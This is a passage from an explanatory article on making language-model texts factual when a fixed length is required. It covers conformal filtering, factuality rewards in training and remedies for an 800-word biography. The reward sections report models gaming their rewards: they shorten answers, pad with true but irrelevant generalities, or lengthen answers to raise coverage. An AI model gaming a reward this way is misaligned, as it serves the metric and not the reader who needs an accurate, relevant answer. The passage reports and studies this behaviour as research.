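The 80% guarantee is an average over prompts like those in the calibration data, so texts about famous people might do better and texts about minor judges worse. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees for separate groups of prompts. The 80% guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly chose half of their 50 prompts for calibration, the share of texts without errors had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

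A text with no claims counts as correct, so the filter can meet its target by deleting everything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict targets often left empty or uninformative answers, even though the models had reference texts to work from. The guarantee also failed when the test prompts differed from the calibration data or when the researchers added distractors. However, small models trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim scored claims for the filter at least as well as large language models did, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

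#### Why refilling the gaps breaks it

A client who needs 200 words might ask the model to replace the 100 that the filter removed. But Mohri and Hashimoto's result assumes that joining the remaining claims adds no new ones. The replacement claims have not passed the filter, and the model has probably already used the facts it knows best. If it adds five claims that each have an independent 70% chance of being true, there is only a 17% chance that all five are true. If the filtered text had an 80% chance of being free of errors, adding these claims would reduce that to about 13%.

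Filtering the new claims and repeating until the text is long enough does not restore the guarantee, because the threshold was set using single drafts and each extra round gives more false claims a chance to score above it. A developer could calibrate the whole loop on texts refilled in the same way, but the threshold would then probably have to rise, and for an obscure judge the loop might never reach the target length. Adding sentences that make no factual claim would lengthen the text without affecting the guarantee, but those sentences would be padding.

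### Rewarding accuracy in training

Removing length bias from a reward model takes away one incentive to pad, but it doesn't reward accuracy. Developers can reward accuracy by checking a model's claims during training and using the results as a reward.

Factual precision alone makes a poor reward. An answer with one certain fact has a precision of 100%, while an answer with 40 correct facts out of 50 has 80%, so a model can earn more by writing less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by researchers at Meta, reports that training solely for accuracy could produce much shorter and less detailed answers. Their reward therefore has three parts:

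reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

S is the number of supported claims, and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third parts count.

Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero, but it also makes very short answers less attractive. One correct claim now scores 0.50, and ten correct claims score 0.91. Forty correct claims out of 50 score only 0.78, so a cautious answer can still score higher than a longer one that contains errors.

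The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations and averaged the results over six sets of prompts. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
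| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The precision reward made the answers here less relevant but did not shorten them, since they contained more supported claims than before. Rewarding detail as well raised precision further, but mostly because the model added true generalities. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The judge's biography would have the same problem if it turned into an essay on water rights.

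The relevance term countered this, and the researchers' main model uses it without a separate term for detail. Giving detail a high weight nearly doubled the number of supported claims but again made the answers less relevant.

Checking claims during training also takes a lot of computing power. The team cut the time for a VeriScore check from about two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, but the checks alone occupied 32 high-end graphics processors.

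Amatya and colleagues got much weaker results from the same reward. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used a tenth of the original amount of training, so this does not refute the published gains. But the reward still rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because its precision term outweighed its relevance term. They tried five published methods and could not fully reproduce the original results of any of them. None of the five substantially improved on the untrained model in their shared tests.

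#### Charging for unnecessary claims

Developers often reward a model for covering a list of points that a good answer should contain. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical questions. Coverage rose, but the answers grew longer and less accurate. An AI judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 10.6% of the time.

The FORK reward combines coverage with a form of precision in which a sentence counts only if it is correct and necessary. Sentences that make the same point share the credit for it, so repeating a point does not increase the reward. Coverage stayed about the same, and the judge now preferred the trained model 68.0% of the time. In one comparison, the answers were 2.6 times shorter than with the coverage reward. AI graders judged correctness and necessity, so the method could still reward inventions they miss.

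*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) deducts a fixed penalty, ε, for every claim. A correct claim scores 1 − ε and a wrong one scores −ε, so a claim with probability p of being true scores p − ε on average. Including a claim therefore raises the model's expected score only when p is greater than ε. If ε is 0.1, even a claim with a 20% chance of being true raises the expected score, but if ε is 0.5, a claim has to be more likely true than false.

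*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a reward for truthfulness with one for covering a checklist of facts. It bases the reward on verified facts that the original model could already generate, which should encourage detail without encouraging guesses.

The tests of these rewards used ordinary questions rather than briefs with a minimum length, so they do not show whether a model that has learned to leave out doubtful claims would still do so when asked for 800 words.

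### When the text must have 800 words

A user who needs a fixed length has fewer good options, because most remedies remove text without supplying anything to replace it.

| Remedy | Likely effect on the judge's 800-word biography |
|---|---|
| Maximum, range or permission to stop | Ends after about 200 words |
| Optional keywords | Removes misleading cues but adds no material |
| Factuality-Controlled Generation | Gives up doubtful details and becomes shorter |
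| Conformal filtering | Loses a large share of its claims |
| Factuality rewards | Contains fewer inventions, but may digress or fall short |
| Retrieval | Gains true material if sources exist |
| Broader topic | Can reach 800 words, but is no longer only a biography |

Retrieval and a broader topic are therefore the best places to start. The client could search court records and newspaper archives, then change the subject to the judge and the dispute over water rights. A text with 200 words on the judge and 600 on the dispute and the law behind it could be accurate throughout. The sentence about water law that was padding in a biography would now be relevant. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the second topic was another part of the same person's life, so this change goes beyond what they tested. It also works only if the model has reliable material on the dispute.

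The client should still check the draft. If a claim fails that check, replacing it with a fact from the sources is safer than asking the model for another claim about the judge.

For a famous subject, the client could also ask for a longer draft than it needs and then cut it. A 1,600-word draft that loses half its claims leaves about 800 words, and the conformal guarantee can still hold if the calibration drafts were equally long. This would not help with the judge, because a longer draft would contain more claims but no more known facts.
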